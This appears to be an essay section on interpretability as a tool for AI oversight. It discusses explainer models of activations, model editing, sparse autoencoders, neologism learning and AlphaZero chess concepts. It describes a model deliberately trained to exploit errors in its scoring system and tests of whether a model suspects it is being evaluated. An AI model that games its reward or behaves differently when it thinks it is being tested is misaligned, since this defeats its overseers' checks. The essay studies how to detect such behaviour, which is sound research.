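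Even readable descriptions contained many false claims. One included the claim that a text mentioned a particular Korean chronicle, but the text was about Korean historical records and never named that one. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could read, because they could not check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way.

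For beliefs, the researchers indirectly tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, even when it did not say so. Nobody can observe such a suspicion, but some changes should strengthen or weaken it. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests, the descriptions mentioned testing equally often or less often in every case. They mentioned it in only 2 of 50 conversations from the company's own coding work, both of which were about designing tests. An overseer could check a label for a hidden feature in the same way, if they knew enough about the feature to predict what should make it more or less likely.

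### Does the label describe the model or the tool?

A label for a feature can pass one intervention test and fail another. Chalmers describes researchers who edited the part of a language model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The edited model said that the tower was in Rome and told people who wanted to see it to fly there. But when the researchers prompted the model with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". They had changed something that affects what the model says about the tower, but it was not quite a belief about where the tower is.

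However, a failed intervention does not always mean the label is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a poem whose second line Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently planned to end with "rabbit". They edited the description so that the plan was about a mouse. Adding the difference between the two versions to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time, but replacing the activations completely had no effect. In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement worked at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The label may have been right in both models, with the larger one also storing its plan somewhere else.

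What an overseer finds can also depend on the tool's training data and which layer of the model it reads. Anthropic researchers had a model read invented documents about errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to exploit those errors. An AI agent using a sparse autoencoder could discover what the model was doing when the autoencoder's training data included the documents, but failed when the data left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on general text. It had a pattern for chocolate in recipes, one of the things the scoring system supposedly liked, but none for exploiting the scoring system in general. Their written descriptions did mention that general idea, but only when generated from a layer near the middle of the model, not from one two-thirds of the way through.

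One reply is that a feature can be real even if a tool misses it. This reply is less convincing if two tools divide the same activations in incompatible ways, because the features might then depend on how each tool groups the activations, as constellations depend on how observers group stars. Agreement between different tools would help to rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder patterns generally supported their descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific.

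The explainer's own assumptions can also shape the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started training with summaries from another Claude model, Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. The finished descriptions kept the style of those summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations for the summaries, but they did not study this carefully. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. An overseer who asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, has already suggested an answer.

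This matters most when a model's concepts differ from ours. A linguist who expects every language to have a word for rabbits will probably find one. An explainer trained on human text may likewise report that a model has the concept "diamond" when it has only a similar one, because "diamond" is the closest word the explainer knows.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues proposed avoiding misleading labels by creating new words. They add a word to a model's vocabulary, use it in ordinary sentences, and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

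In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Each word stood for one of seven properties an answer can have, such as flattery, and was trained on 700 questions. The prompt asked for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and the training favoured answers with the property over the model's usual ones. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. To check its explanation, they replaced the word with the explanation in 100 new questions and measured whether the answers had the property.

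The table shows how far each wording moved the answers from the model's usual behaviour (0 percent) towards that of the training examples (100 percent).

| Property | New word | Model's explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

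The explanations often worked about as well as the new word, although nobody had trained the model to explain it. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote each explanation by condensing the model's answers to twelve questions. Gemini may sometimes have described how those answers were written instead of what they said about the word.

An explanation can also work on a model without helping a person. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma's suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Both models responded as if "lack" meant something like "brief", which no English speaker would guess. This test therefore shows whether an explanation has the right effect on a model, but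 it would take a separate test to show whether a reader could use the explanation to recognise the property.

In most of these experiments, people chose a property they already understood and taught the model a word for it. One experiment used a less familiar property: the new word stood for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People have no ordinary word for this property and cannot detect it by reading an answer. The model produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28 percent of the time when it contained five examples instead. People could use the word to request the property and rely on Gemini to check the result, much as Putnam could talk about elms and rely on experts to identify them.

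The researchers did not allow the model to write the new words, so a person could use a word to direct the model to a property, but the model could not use it to point out the property to a person.

### Teaching people a model's concepts

People can also learn a concept from a model without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction v in AlphaZero's activations and searched for the simplest one that met their conditions:

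minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to the conditions for the concept.

This favours directions whose numbers are mostly zero. The researchers were mainly interested in concepts that explain a plan of several moves. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and use it, and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

They then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most strong players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often after studying its moves than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

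A grandmaster who chooses the same move as AlphaZero may not have the same concept. The grandmaster might retreat the queen to protect the king, while AlphaZero might retreat it to prepare an attack. Testing more positions could reveal the difference, because the two reasons would sometimes lead to different moves. The traveller used the same method to test whether "tarn" meant the jug or its colour. With only four players, the study also provides little evidence about how easily other people could learn such concepts.

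Schut and colleagues emphasise that chess has the advantage of letting people check whether a concept is any good. The rules decide who has won, and players have ratings based on their results. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's queen move can play on from that position against strong opponents and see what happens. The researchers note that such checks are much harder at the frontiers of science or medicine.

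An overseer could try to learn a concept from the vault's predictor in the same way, by studying situations in which a certain pattern is active. After enough examples, the overseer might be able to predict when the pattern will appear. That would show that the overseer can recognise the model's state, but not that the state tracks a real danger to the diamond. Showing that would require inspecting the vault on nights with and without the pattern, and would work only for dangers the inspectors can detect.
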